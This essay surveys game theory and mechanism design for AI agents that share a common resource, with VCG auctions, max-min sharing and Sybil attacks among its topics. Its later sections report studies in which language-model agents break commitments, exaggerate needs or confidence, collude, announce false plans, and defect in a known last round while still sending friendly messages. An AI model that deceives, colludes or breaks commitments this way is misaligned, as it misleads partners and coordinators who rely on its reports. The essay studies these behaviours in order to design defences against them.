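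After one agent leaves, others will more naturally follow as long as they gain by it than all leave or all stay. If one member left a coalition of four in the fund, the remaining three would be unstable, so another would leave and a pair would remain. The first agent to leave would then face a fund with two more separate users, not just one more. It would lose 2/d from this and gain only (ln 4)/d, or about 1.39/d, from its higher spending, so it stays. Repeating the argument for larger groups gives stable sizes of 2, 4, 6, 9, 12 and so on. Out of ten agents, nine can cooperate while one stays outside, and the fund grows by 1 per cent a year. If only two of the ten cooperated, it would shrink by 13 per cent a year.

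*Farsightedness in a coalitional Great Fish War* (2010) applies this kind of reasoning to the fish war and also finds wide scope for cooperation. The requirements are stronger if agents cannot see the stock or the catches in real time. Software agents may not reason this far ahead. A coordinator could do the calculation for them and announce the result, though the agents would still have to believe it.

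The danger of losing the resource altogether may also help hold a group together, but much less than a comparison of long-run payoffs suggests. Walker and colleagues add a risk of permanent collapse to the fish war, which is higher when fewer fish remain after the harvest. If an exit would lead the agents to fish out the stock, and they compare only long-run payoffs, the full coalition is stable for any number of agents. But an agent that leaves earns something while the stock runs down. When Walker and colleagues count these earnings, the full coalition is stable only with two agents, a low discount rate and a slow-growing stock. The calculations for the fund already include such earnings, since they start from the balance on the day of the exit.

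### How quickly over-use must come to light

An agent can also stay in the agreement and quietly take more than its share. Suppose all n agents follow the joint plan until one starts to overuse the fund. The others notice after L years, and everyone then switches permanently to the feedback equilibrium.

Until they notice, the others each keep spending dx/n. With logarithmic payoffs, the best the overuser can do is to spend dx, as it would alone. Growth during the delay is

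r − d − (n − 1)d/n = r − (2 − 1/n)d,

compared with r − d under the joint plan. After the delay it is r − nd. The overuser's spending is n times as high from the start, relative to the balance, which is worth (ln n)/d. Against this, growth is lower by (1 − 1/n)d during the delay and by (n − 1)d afterwards. Weighting the two periods by 1 − e^(−dL) and e^(−dL), we find that over-use does not pay if

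ln n ≤ (1 − 1/n)(1 − e^(−dL)) + (n − 1)e^(−dL).

The right-hand side can be rearranged to give

ln n ≤ (n − 1)[1/n + (1 − 1/n)e^(−dL)].

When L = 0, this reduces to ln n ≤ n − 1, the earlier result for an exit that ends cooperation. For two agents, e^(−dL) must be at least 0.386, so dL can be at most about 0.95.

| Number of agents | Largest dL | Longest delay when d is 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 47 years |
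| 3 | 1.13 | 56 years |
| 4 | 1.26 | 63 years |
| 10 | 1.75 | 87 years |

Larger groups can tolerate longer delays in detecting over-use because the collapse would hurt the over-user more. The longest tolerable delay shrinks as the discount rate rises. At a rate of 10 per cent a day, two agents have to detect over-use within nine and a half days.

Over-use must be detected sooner if the stock recovers well, because the punishment is milder when rivals still have a decent stock to fish. In the two-agent fish war with the same values as before, over-use must be detected within 13 seasons, compared with 18 in a fund with the same discounting.

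Permanent collapse is also a longer punishment than most cases need. If two agents sharing the fund take ten years to notice over-use, about seven and a half years of selfish spending are enough to deter it, and the agents can then return to the joint plan. If they take one year to notice, eight months are enough, but if they take 30 years, the punishment has to last about 36. Short punishments matter because detection is sometimes wrong. If a coordinator misreads a bad harvest as over-use, a permanent collapse destroys the gain from cooperation, just as the failure of a central controller would.

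A threat works only if the agents believe that the others will carry it out. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) examines this for the fish war using three increasingly strict requirements. The first is credibility, which means that carrying out the threat must itself be an equilibrium. Returning to the feedback equilibrium meets this requirement because no agent gains by holding back alone. The second is that the agreement must be voluntary, supported by nothing stronger than the threat of its own collapse.

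The third requirement is the hardest to meet. Once cooperation has collapsed, every agent would gain by forgiving the offender and starting again. If the agents expect this, the threat no longer deters defection, so Cave also asks whether an agreement would hold if the agents could renegotiate. In the RAND version of the paper, Cave concludes that threats can make all the agents better off, but adds that repeated or severe defections limit how much cooperation is possible.

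A manager can avoid this problem by punishing only the offender. In a model that Rettieva reviews, two fishing fleets each work half of a lake, and a referee shrinks the territory of a fleet that overfishes. In the simulation, the offender's territory fell from 50 to 10 per cent of the lake and its catch from 1,420 to 900 fish per period, while the honest fleet caught slightly more with less effort. When the fleets had to punish each other, the honest one had to send out more boats at its own expense. For AI agents, the equivalent of territory is a rate limit. The owner of a service can lower it for the offender alone, so the honest agents have no reason to call off the punishment.

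### Agreements that still hold later

An agreement is time-consistent if every party still has reason to keep it at any later moment. An agreement that everyone stands to gain from at the start can fail this test if the parties receive their gains at different times.

Suppose two agents share a server for two periods, and each gets 4 per period if they act selfishly. Under the joint plan, A gets 2 and B gets 10 in the first period, and A gets 10 and B gets 0 in the second. Over both periods A gets 12 and B gets 10, which is more than the 8 each would get if they acted selfishly. But when the second period begins, B already has its 10 and would get nothing more from the plan, so it now prefers to act selfishly and get 4.

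The remedy, which Leon Petrosyan introduced in the 1970s, is to pay out the gain as the game proceeds. The agents choose a rule for dividing the gain and apply it both to the whole game and to what remains of it at each later moment. The gain over both periods is 22 − 16 = 6, so an equal split entitles each agent to 8 + 3 = 11. From the second period on, the gain is 10 − 8 = 2, which entitles each agent to 4 + 1 = 5. Each agent should therefore receive 11 − 5 = 6 in the first period. To achieve this, B hands over 4 in the first period and receives 5 in the second. At the start of each period, both agents then expect more than selfish use would give them.

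In continuous time, write ξᵢ(t) for what agent i is still entitled to at time t. The payment at that moment is

βᵢ(t) = dξᵢ(t) − ξ̇ᵢ(t),

the return on the remaining entitlement less any increase in it. When the agents sharing the fund are identical, an equal split of spending already satisfies this, and no transfers are needed.

A partner may leave even when it has no good reason to. Yeung (2006), in *An Irrational-Behavior-Proof Condition In Cooperative Differential Games*, proposed a test for this. Add what an agent has received up to the breakdown to what it can get by acting selfishly afterwards. The agreement passes if the sum is never less than the agent would have got by acting selfishly from the start. In the fund, cooperation that breaks down after t years leaves each agent better off by

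(1 − e^(−dt))(n − 1 − ln n)/d,

which is never negative. If two agents cooperate for ten years and then stop, each is still about 6 per cent better off in terms of permanent spending, because the fund then stands at 1,350 instead of 1,105.

Rettieva uses a stricter version of Yeung's test, in which cooperating for one more period must be worthwhile at every step, and finds it easier to check. *The Detalization of the Irrational Behavior Proof Condition* (2010) extends Yeung's test to groups and shows that Shapley payments recalculated over time pass it in a pollution game.

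These tests cover agents that leave the agreement openly, but not agents that secretly overuse the fund. If one of two agents overuses the fund from the first day and the other notices after ten years, the honest agent ends up about 3 per cent worse off than if it had never cooperated. About five and a half years of honest cooperation before the overuse begins would make up for this loss, so new partners need the closest monitoring.

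### Partners with different patience

Unequal patience can undermine an agreement even if nobody cheats. Suppose agent 1 discounts the future at 2 per cent and agent 2 at 4 per cent, and they divide a fund of 1,000 on paper, with 300 for agent 1 and 700 for agent 2. Each spends from its own part as it would if it were the only user. Agent 1's part then grows by 3 per cent a year and agent 2's by 1 per cent. Both agents are better off than under selfish use, which would shrink the fund.

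Agent 2 prefers this agreement as long as its share is at least 61 per cent of the total. After about 21 years its share falls below that, because agent 1 has saved more. Agent 2 then gains by ending the agreement and spending from agent 1's savings. A larger initial share for agent 2 only postpones this. The longest possible delay is about 71 years, but in that case agent 1 would gain nothing by joining.

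Bataille and Zou (2024), in *International Fisheries Agreements*, proved a similar result for two countries that share a fish stock. If the countries differ in patience and divide the joint payoff by any fixed rule, the agreement breaks down in finite time. Their motivating case is Norway, which left a herring agreement in 2002 because the quotas dated from when fish were scarce. The stock had since recovered and its migration had changed, and the recovery made leaving more attractive. Bataille and Zou show that shares based on a Shapley value that changes over time remove the reason to leave. They assume that the countries at first expect the coalition to last forever, which is strange given that the countries later choose when to leave, but the example of the fund does not need this assumption. If a coordinator can turn the paper accounts into real ones that only their owners can use, the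 problem disappears, but the agents no longer share a resource.

Wu, Tur and Ye (2025), in *Sustainable cooperation on the hybrid pollution-control game with heterogeneous players*, consider two farsighted players and one myopic player that pollute a common environment, which absorbs pollution faster in some seasons than in others. The myopic player pollutes at its maximum rate when it is alone, but pollutes less as soon as it joins a coalition with either of the others. This is because a coalition is defined to maximise the sum of its members' payoffs, which includes the farsighted players' costs from pollution. The label "myopic" is slightly misleading, because all three players discount at the same rate and the myopic one simply bears no cost from pollution.

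A myopic player needs compensation for cutting back. If the environment absorbs pollution at a constant rate, the payoffs that Wu and colleagues use imply that the player's partners gain exactly twice what the player loses, so a payment that suits both sides is always possible. Wu and colleagues work out a seasonal schedule of payments that keeps the agreement time-consistent. A coordinator of AI agents may therefore not need to make short-sighted agents more patient if it can pay them for restraint as they go.

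### When everyone knows the last round

Threats work only if agents can carry them out later. In the earlier table, mutual restraint gives each agent 3, mutual heavy use gives each 1, and heavy use against a restrained partner gives 4. If the game has ten rounds and both agents know it, neither can punish heavy use in round ten, so both choose it. Their choices in round nine then have no effect on round ten, so they choose heavy use in that round too, and so on back to the first round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a short proof of this unravelling for a game in which agents take turns donating.

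Parilina and Zaccour (2021), in *Payment schemes for sustaining cooperation in dynamic games*, prevent overuse in the last round by saving some of the early gains to raise the last payments. In the table, an agent gets 4 by overusing in the last round and only 3 by holding back. Suppose a trustee withholds slightly more than 1 from each agent in the first round and returns it after the last round if the agent has kept to the plan. Holding back in the last round is then worth slightly more than 4. The same deposit works for any game of two or more rounds, since an agent that overuses earlier loses later cooperation as well as the deposit.

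This example also shows why time consistency is not enough. In round ten, an agent expects 3 from the agreement and 1 if both agents use the resource selfishly, so the agreement is individually rational. But the agent can get 4 by overusing the resource while its partner holds back. Parilina and Zaccour point out that payment schedules of Petrosyan's type generally do not rule this out. Those schedules also take a lot of work if they need a value for every possible group at every stage, which is 310 values for five agents and ten stages. A deposit avoids this work, but someone has to hold it and judge who has broken the rules. It also requires a payoff that can be saved for the last round, such as credits rather than fast response times.

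Cooperation between language models does not always unravel as a repeated game nears its end. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which covers 7,668 ten-round games, some models cooperated until near the end and then defected, while others mostly cooperated even in the last round. In comparable experiments with people, 10 to 20 per cent typically still cooperate in the last round. Fairness and mutual benefit appeared in the reasoning of the models that kept cooperating, but these models may simply tend not to reason backwards from the end.

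Capability probably explains part of the difference. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested smaller models that run on local hardware. At all but one setting for the randomness of its answers, a model with 32 billion parameters kept contributing its usual amount even when the prompt identified the final round. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), by contrast, cooperation often collapsed in the final round under all conditions, and one agent wrote that no opportunities for cooperation or punishment remained. *M3-BENCH* (2026) describes a game in which Kimi-K2-Thinking knew in advance how long the game would last. Self-interest became steadily more prominent in the model's reasoning until it defected in round ten, while its messages to its partner stayed friendly.

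A coordinator should therefore not assume that models are too simple or too kind to exploit a last round. Hiding the end date is an easy precaution. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that were not told that a game would last 15 rounds cooperated at rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through to the end. The study had no version with a known end, so it doesn't show how much hiding the end contributed to cooperation. Agents may guess the end date if every contract lasts a month, so a random end date is safer.

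### Coalitions of language models

The theory of stable coalitions assumes that agents know what they would get in each group and act on it. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested how language models choose groups. The experiment used six agents, two running on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. The agents had to form teams to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, every agent considered whether to stay in its team or move, and one agent could move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds.

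Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes under each of six conditions. When the agents were asked a plain question about their preferences, 41.8 per cent of episodes ended in a stable division into teams. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 per cent. A prompt that led them through each team's skills, the overlaps, the likely performance, the effort of coordinating and their own share of the value raised it to 73.2 per cent. When asked to compare the same two teams again, the agents gave the same answer 86 per cent of the time, up from 64 per cent with the plain question.

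"Stable" here means that no agent said it would rather be elsewhere, though an agent might still gain by moving. Guo and colleagues value a team of k agents by averaging the team's best scores in each of the three skills and subtracting 0.15k^1.3 for coordination. The members share this value equally. In their worked example, the first agent would get 0.31 alone and 0.10 in a pair with the second. The six agents in the experiment would each get at least 0.51 alone, at most 0.20 in any pair, and even less in larger teams. By this formula, the only stable outcome is for every agent to work alone.

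The agents formed teams anyway, so they were not maximising the payoff in the theory. The results for a greedy rule, which is supposed to put each agent where its share is highest, are also hard to explain. The rule should have left each of the six agents on its own and been stable every time, but Guo and colleagues report stability in 52.1 per cent of episodes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how consistent the models' answers are than about stability in the theory's sense. Guo and colleagues argue that consistency matters more than perfect rationality.

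The 73.2 per cent figure should be treated with caution for two other reasons. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the same figure for groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents, although the original experiment had six. Also, an agent's payoff in the experiment depended only on its own team, so agents outside a team could not benefit from that team's restraint. In the fund, the benefit to outsiders limits stable coalitions to pairs.

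*When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often agents broke their stated commitments over ten rounds of several games, in groups where every agent ran the same model. In a tragedy of the commons, GPT agents broke 74 per cent of their commitments on average, Claude agents 54 per cent and Llama agents 10 per cent. The Claude agents' rate fell from 95 per cent in the first round to 41 per cent in the tenth, when the GPT agents still broke 71 per cent. In the Diner's Dilemma, however, where a group splits a restaurant bill and each member is tempted to order an expensive dish, Llama agents broke 98 per cent of their commitments and Claude agents 27 per cent. A coordinator therefore cannot pick a trustworthy model from its record in a different game, and should base any detection or deposit scheme on what agents take from the resource, not on what they promise.

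## Getting honest reports of need

A coordinator can measure what agents take from a resource, but often only the agents know how much they need. The joint optimum depends on those needs, so the coordinator has to ask. An agent that wants a larger allocation then has a reason to exaggerate, and its owner can make it do so with one line in a prompt, such as an instruction to mark every request as urgent.

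*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five agents that provide image, text, video, code and voice services from one server. Each does its own work better if it requests more computing power, but when the combined requests exceed a threshold, the server cuts every agent's allocation. Whether an agent gains by exaggerating its need depends on the rule the server uses to turn requests into allocations.

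### Rationing six units

Suppose a resource has a fixed capacity of 6 units. Agent 1 needs 5 and agent 2 needs 2. Each unit is worth 1 to an agent until it has what it needs, and further units are worth nothing.

Under proportional rationing, each agent gets a share of the capacity in proportion to its report. If both agents report honestly, agent 1 gets 4.29 units and agent 2 gets 1.71. If agent 2 reports 3 instead, it gets 2.25, which more than covers its need, and agent 1 drops to 3.75. Agent 1 can respond by raising its own report. The agents need 7 units in total but have only 6, so at least one is always short and gains by asking for more.

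If the owner caps reports at 10, agent 1 ends up reporting 10 and agent 2 reports anything from 5 to 10. When both report 10, each gets 3 units. Agent 2 then leaves 1 unit idle while agent 1 is 2 units short, and the owner learns nothing about either agent's need.

Max-min sharing avoids this. The owner raises all the allocations together, stops raising an agent's allocation when it reaches the amount the agent reported, and continues with the others until the capacity runs out. Here both allocations rise to 2, then agent 2's stops and agent 1's continues to 4.

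Neither agent can gain by lying. Agent 2 already has everything it needs, and agent 1 gets the 4 units that agent 2 leaves whether it reports 5, 10 or 100. More generally, an agent's report affects its own allocation only by determining when the owner stops adding to it. An agent that reports too little may miss units it could have had. If it reports too much, either the capacity runs out first and the lie changes nothing, or the agent receives units it has no use for. Max-min sharing is therefore a truthful mechanism, an allocation rule under which no agent gains by misreporting its needs, whatever the others report.

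The argument fails if spare units are worth something. If agent 2 can store a unit or sell it, it will report 3 and get 3.

Max-min sharing also ignores how much each agent values a unit. Suppose a unit is worth 10 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2. The joint optimum gives agent 1 all 5 units it needs and agent 2 the remaining one, for a total value of 51. Max-min sharing yields 42. The owner could ask the agents what a unit is worth to them, but if they lose nothing by exaggerating, both will name a high figure.

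### Paying for the loss to others

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism uses payments to give agents an incentive to report honestly. The coordinator asks each agent how much it values each possible allocation, chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others.

Suppose there are two slots, and three agents value one at 9, 6 and 4. The first two agents win.

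| | Others' best total without this agent | Others' total with it | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (values a slot at 9) | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent 2 (values a slot at 6) | 9 + 4 = 13 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Agent 3 (values a slot at 4) | 9 + 6 = 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Each winner pays 4 because it keeps agent 3 from getting a slot that agent 3 values at 4. A winner's own report does not affect this price. Agent 1 would pay the same if it reported 5, and it would lose its slot if it reported 3. If agent 3 reported 7, it would win a slot but pay 6 for something it values at 4.

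To see why this works in general, let vⱼ(a) be agent j's reported value for an allocation a, and let a* be the allocation that the coordinator chooses. Agent i pays

pᵢ = max over a of Σ vⱼ(a) − Σ vⱼ(a*), with both sums over the agents other than i.

Agent i's payoff is its true value for a* less this payment. This equals i's true value plus the others' reported values at a*, minus the best total the others could have without i. Nothing i reports can change the subtracted total, so i does best when the coordinator chooses a* to maximize the sum of i's true value and the others' reported values. The coordinator does this when i reports the truth.

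*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) lists three properties that a desirable mechanism should have. Honest reporting should be at least as good for an agent as any alternative, an honest agent should never lose by taking part, and the allocation should be the best possible when everyone is honest. VCG has all three. In the example with 6 units worth 10 or 1 each, VCG reaches the total of 51. Agent 1 pays 1 for the unit it takes from agent 2, and agent 2 pays nothing.

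The Kelly mechanism guarantees only three quarters of the best total, but each agent reports just a single number. Under VCG, an agent may have to report its value for every allocation it could receive. According to *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (2025), agents are unwilling to send a central authority this much information about their costs. The paper proposes a version in which each agent settles on a value function and then exchanges messages only with its neighbours in a network. Agents may decline to take part, but if all of them decline, the authority charges them a large sum. The design therefore still needs a central authority that can collect money.

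### What the payments cost

VCG assumes that an agent's payoff is the value it gets from the allocation minus its payment, in units the agent cares about. It also has three practical weaknesses.

1. The budget does not balance. The winners in the slot example pay 8, and this money has to leave the group. If the coordinator refunded a third of it to each agent, agent 3 could report 5.9, raise the price to 5.9 and increase its refund from 2.67 to 3.93.
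2. The coordinator has to find the best allocation exactly, which can take too long when there are many agents and constraints.
3. Agents can collude. Agent 3 sets the price although it wins nothing. If it reports 0, the winners save 8 between them, so they can easily afford to bribe it.

The first weakness matters most when the agents' owners have no claim on the money. In a free lottery for the two slots, each agent would win two times in three and get 6, 4 or 2.67 on average. All three would prefer this to the 5, 2 and 0 they net under VCG, although the lottery lowers the average total value of the slots from 15 to 12.67. The coordinator can return some of the money without giving agents a reason to misreport if each agent's refund depends only on the others' reports. Suppose a fourth agent values a slot at 3, and each agent gets back half the price that the other three would have set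 without it. The refunds then total 6.5 of the 8 collected. But with only three agents, this formula returns nothing, because the two slots are enough for any two agents and the price without the third would be zero.

A memory-scheduling problem illustrates the second weakness. A server has 6 GB of memory. Agent A has a job that needs 4 GB and is worth 9 to it, and B and C each have a job that needs 3 GB and is worth 6. The best schedule runs B and C, for a total of 12. A common shortcut accepts jobs in order of value per gigabyte, which puts A first and leaves no room for the others. A must then pay the 12 that B and C would have got, so it loses 3 by being honest. If A reported a value of 7 instead, it would rank behind B and C and avoid the loss. The gain from such a lie is at most the gap between the shortcut's total and the best total, so it is small when the shortcut comes close to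 the best schedule.

*The Deterministic Horizon* argues more broadly that VCG cannot work for language models at all. VCG assumes that each agent has one valuation, but a model's preferences depend on its prompt. The paper argues that for any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts makes honest reporting worse than lying. This argument seems to require judging the report by the model's valuation under one prompt and the payoff by its valuation under another. The proof above still holds if we take the value to the agent's user as the true valuation. However, a badly worded prompt can lead the model to misstate that value by mistake, which no payment rule corrects.

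### One agent under several names

Truthful mechanisms usually rely on each agent reporting only once. Software is easy to copy, so one owner can register the same agent several times. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

Suppose two agents share a capacity of 6 under max-min sharing and each wants 8. Each gets 3. If one agent registers under two names, each of the three names gets 2, so that agent gets 4 and its rival gets 2. If the rival also registers under two names, both are back at 3, but each now has a reason to add a third name.

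VCG can fail even more badly when an agent wants several slots. Suppose agent 1 needs two slots together and values the pair at 10, while agent 2 values the same pair at 9, so agent 1 should win. If agent 2 instead appears as two agents that each claim to value a single slot at 10, they win both slots and pay nothing. Each false agent's payment is zero because the best possible total for the others without it would be 10, which the other false agent already gets.

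*On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) considers allocation rules for a coordinator that cannot check identities. The rules treat equal bids alike, never cut an agent's share because it bids more, and hand out the whole resource, and they are paired with the payments that make honest bidding optimal. The paper proves that when a single number describes each agent's value, the only such rule that is safe against false names gives everything to the highest bidder. A coordinator that wants to divide a resource among several anonymous agents therefore has to give up one of the other properties.

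The owner could discourage false names by not handing out the whole resource. Under equal sharing, an agent that adds a second name gets two of the new, smaller shares instead of one of the old. To remove any gain from this, each share must shrink by at least half whenever the number of names rises by one. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) derives that with n names, the owner can hand out at most n/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the resource. This is all of it for two names, three quarters for three and half for four. For ten names it is only 2 per cent, so the remedy is useless for any sizeable group.

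A registration fee works better if it exceeds the value of a second name, which is one unit in the example with two agents. But honest agents must pay the fee too, so those with small needs may stay away. Another option is to divide the resource in proportion to what each agent pays, as the Kelly mechanism does. An agent that splits its bid between two names then gets the same total share for the same total payment.

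The simplest remedy is to tie the allocation to something harder to copy than an agent. Anthropic's limits apply to a whole organisation, so an organisation gains no capacity by starting more agents under its account. This remedy is only as reliable as the provider's check that no organisation holds two accounts, and an open network may have nobody to make that check.

### When needs change

The dynamic pivot mechanism extends VCG to a stock by charging each agent for what its use costs the others later as well as now. Let W₋ᵢ be the highest expected total that the agents other than i could get from now on if i were absent, with later payoffs discounted. In each period, agent i pays

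W₋ᵢ now − (the others' value this period + b × the expected W₋ᵢ next period),

where b is the discount factor and next period's W₋ᵢ depends on the stock that today's use leaves behind.

Suppose a pool contains one API credit that nobody will replace. Agent A can use it today for a value of 5, and agent B will be able to use it tomorrow for a value of 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, B's use is worth 3.8 today, so giving the credit to A maximizes their total value. A pays 3.8, the value B loses, and nets 1.2. An ordinary VCG auction held today would charge A nothing because nobody else wants the credit yet, so A would claim it even for a job worth 0.1.

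The guarantee of honesty is weaker than before, because honest reporting is sure to be best for an agent in every period only if the others are honest too. It also requires that the coordinator know how needs tend to change and that each agent's needs change independently of the others'. Electric vehicle owners violate the independence condition when they all need more charge on a cold evening. In each period, the coordinator must also solve one planning problem for the whole group and one more for each agent, with that agent left out, so 20 agents require 21 problems.

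Repeated reporting also makes collusion easier to sustain. The three agents that compete for two slots every day can take turns staying out, so the other two face no competition and pay nothing. They then average 6, 4 and 2.67 a day, as in the free lottery. Agent 1 has the most to gain by cheating, since it can claim a slot on its day off, pay 4 and net 5. If the others respond by competing every day from then on, agent 1 gains nothing by cheating as long as its discount factor is at least about 0.73 per day.

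### Do language models exaggerate?

A truthful mechanism makes honesty the best choice, but a language model may not recognise this. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied models whose reported confidence in an answer affected which agents the system selected. The models consistently overstated their confidence when the reports strongly affected selection. The paper's remedy cancels the benefit of being selected, charges each agent for its effect on the others and scores its report against an audit. Agents exaggerated much less when they had help calculating their own payoffs, under both this rule and an alternative, so some of the exaggeration probably came from miscalculation. The remedy's guarantees assume that agents ignore later rounds and do not collude, and its budget may not balance.

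*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It tested language models in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This is VCG with a single slot. Three bidders each had a private value between 0 and 49 dollars. All four older models in the main experiment bid less than their value on average.

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bids | Average bid minus value, rising price |
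|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The models' written plans suggest why. The most common strategy was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. This strategy appeared in 68 per cent of GPT-4o's plans for the second-price auction and 66 per cent of its plans for auctions where winners did pay their own bids.

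In the last column, the price rises step by step and the agent only has to decide whether to stay in. The winner and the payment are the same in theory, but it is easier to see that an agent should stay in until the price reaches its value. With sealed bids, explaining in the prompt that a bid determines whether the agent wins and not what it pays also helped, reducing the average error from 3.20 to 1.95 dollars. Asking the models to think about their opponents' bids raised the error from 3.16 to 3.93 dollars.

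The more capable models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had almost no room to improve, since they were off by an average of only 3 cents under the standard description. But when Zhu and colleagues accurately described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, it mistook the auction for another kind and correctly derived the best strategy for that one, which is to bid two thirds of the item's value when there are three bidders. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. A coordinator should therefore test the exact wording of the rules on every model that will read them.

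Dishonest bids can still produce a good allocation. If all three agents in the slot example bid two thirds of their values, the same two win and the price falls to 2.67. But if agent 2 bids half its value while the others bid honestly, it loses its slot to agent 3 and the total value drops from 15 to 13. Groups that mix different models may therefore do worse than groups of copies. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran a sealed-bid VCG auction 30 times with each of two models, and the allocation was the best possible every time. Llama 4 Scout always bid its true value of 90, while Llama 3.1 8B bid between 75 and 100 and matched its true value only once. This is a narrow test, since the true value never changed. In an earlier run, Llama 4 Scout had seemed less honest because the software took the first number in its answer as the bid instead of the last.

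Some mechanisms reward honesty without payments. If agents want different slots, each can submit a ranking. Random serial dictatorship goes through the agents in random order and gives each one the free slot it ranked highest, so a false ranking can only hurt the agent that submits it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested this and other rules with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in scenarios that assigned jobs and places in schools and nurseries. Five agents competed for five places, and all of them knew everyone's preferences.

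In most settings, both models were honest in close to 100 per cent of cases under random serial dictatorship and under deferred acceptance, in which each place provisionally holds its highest-priority applicant and the rejected ones apply elsewhere. They often misreported under the Boston mechanism, which fills places with first choices before second choices. An agent that ranks a popular place first and misses it may find its second choice gone, so it can sometimes get a better place by lying.

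This suggests that the models respond to incentives and are not simply honest by habit. But under top trading cycles, in which agents in effect swap priorities, Gemini's rate of honest rankings was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent, even though honesty is again the best strategy. Hoshino and colleagues also found that honesty was about 4 percentage points lower when the prompt presented the problem as a job market instead of school admissions. A likely explanation is that the models are less honest when it is harder to see that lying doesn't help, as in the auctions. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning turned off, so it might do better with it on.

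### Lying about plans

Agents that share a resource can also mislead each other directly. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) placed 20 GPT-5 mini agents in a game where they built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours and wore down a shared biosphere. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. The prompt included a false claim that the agents could restore it. In some versions, the agents announced whom they would attack in the next turn.

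Without permission to lie, 44 per cent of the announcements did not match what the agent then did, compared with 65 per cent with explicit permission. Most of the mismatches were threats that the agent did not carry out or attacks on a target other than the one announced. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2 per cent of cases.

These figures probably overstate deliberate lying, because the game changed between the announcement and the attack, and an agent that changed its mind for a good reason counted as a liar. The announcements were also about attacks, so they are weak evidence of how often agents would lie about their needs.

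Bhandary and colleagues also tested showing agents records of how truthful their neighbours had been. These records hardly changed the overall rate of false announcements, but among agents without permission to lie, the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40 to 54 per cent. Without the records, permission to lie also raised this share, from 40 to 46 per cent. The amount of lying is therefore a poor guide to how well a group looks after its resource.

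Honest information from the coordinator can do harm. When the biosphere started at its highest level, telling agents how much remained reduced the share left at the end from 73 to 57 per cent, perhaps because they saw no need to hold back. According to the paper's abstract, this information reduced depletion, but the detailed results show the opposite. Accurate information can also fail to prevent under-use. Ezaki and colleagues found that all five models they tested left capacity unused after the capacity of simulated servers increased, despite shared evidence of the increase.

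### What proposals for agent networks assume

Several recent proposals would let AI agents from different organisations find each other, form teams and share the rewards. Some are described as "incentive-compatible", which in economics usually means that honest reporting is the best strategy. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Internet of Agentic AI*, instead call a team incentive-compatible if each member does at least as well by staying as by leaving. They set the payoff from leaving to zero, so the condition only requires covering every member's costs, which is possible whenever the reward for the task is at least the total cost.

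This does not stop an agent from inflating its costs. Suppose a task pays 10 and two agents have costs of 3 and 4. If the first agent claims 5, the claims add up to 9 and the team still passes the test. If the network reimburses the claims and splits what is left equally, the first agent receives 5.5 instead of 4.5.

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* sketches VCG-style payments but leaves them to future work. Its method for choosing a team adds one agent at a time, as long as the next one contributes more than it costs. In simulations with made-up values, this achieved 99.5 per cent of the best possible total on average, but as little as 66 per cent when the value estimates were noisy or the agents' skills combined in ways the method did not expect. If VCG payments were added, an agent could gain no more by lying than the shortfall from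 the best possible total. Agents would therefore have little reason to lie when the shortfall is 0.5 per cent, but could gain a lot when it is a third of the total.

Someone also has to collect all these payments. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, consider this realistic on commercial platforms that already charge for tokens or API calls, where the operator can adjust its prices. They point out that open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority to enforce payment. Such systems could still use max-min sharing, which requires no money, but only if something prevents an agent from registering twice.

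## What learned agents do with a fixed capacity

Language-model agents that share a fixed capacity without a coordinator do not reliably reach either the Nash equilibrium or the joint optimum. In some experiments they hold back almost as much as a joint plan would require, and in others they overload the resource more often than agents that decide by coin toss. The results depend in large part on whether the best outcome requires the agents to act alike or differently. They also depend on what the agents can see and how long they expect to play.

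### Restraint with instructions

Yao and colleagues gave the Kelly bidding game to agents running on Gemini Pro, a large commercial model from Google. They also used a Cournot game, in which each agent decides how much of a resource to buy and the price per unit equals the total amount bought. If agent i values a unit at bᵢ and buys xᵢ, its payoff is

bᵢxᵢ − xᵢ(x₁ + … + xₙ).

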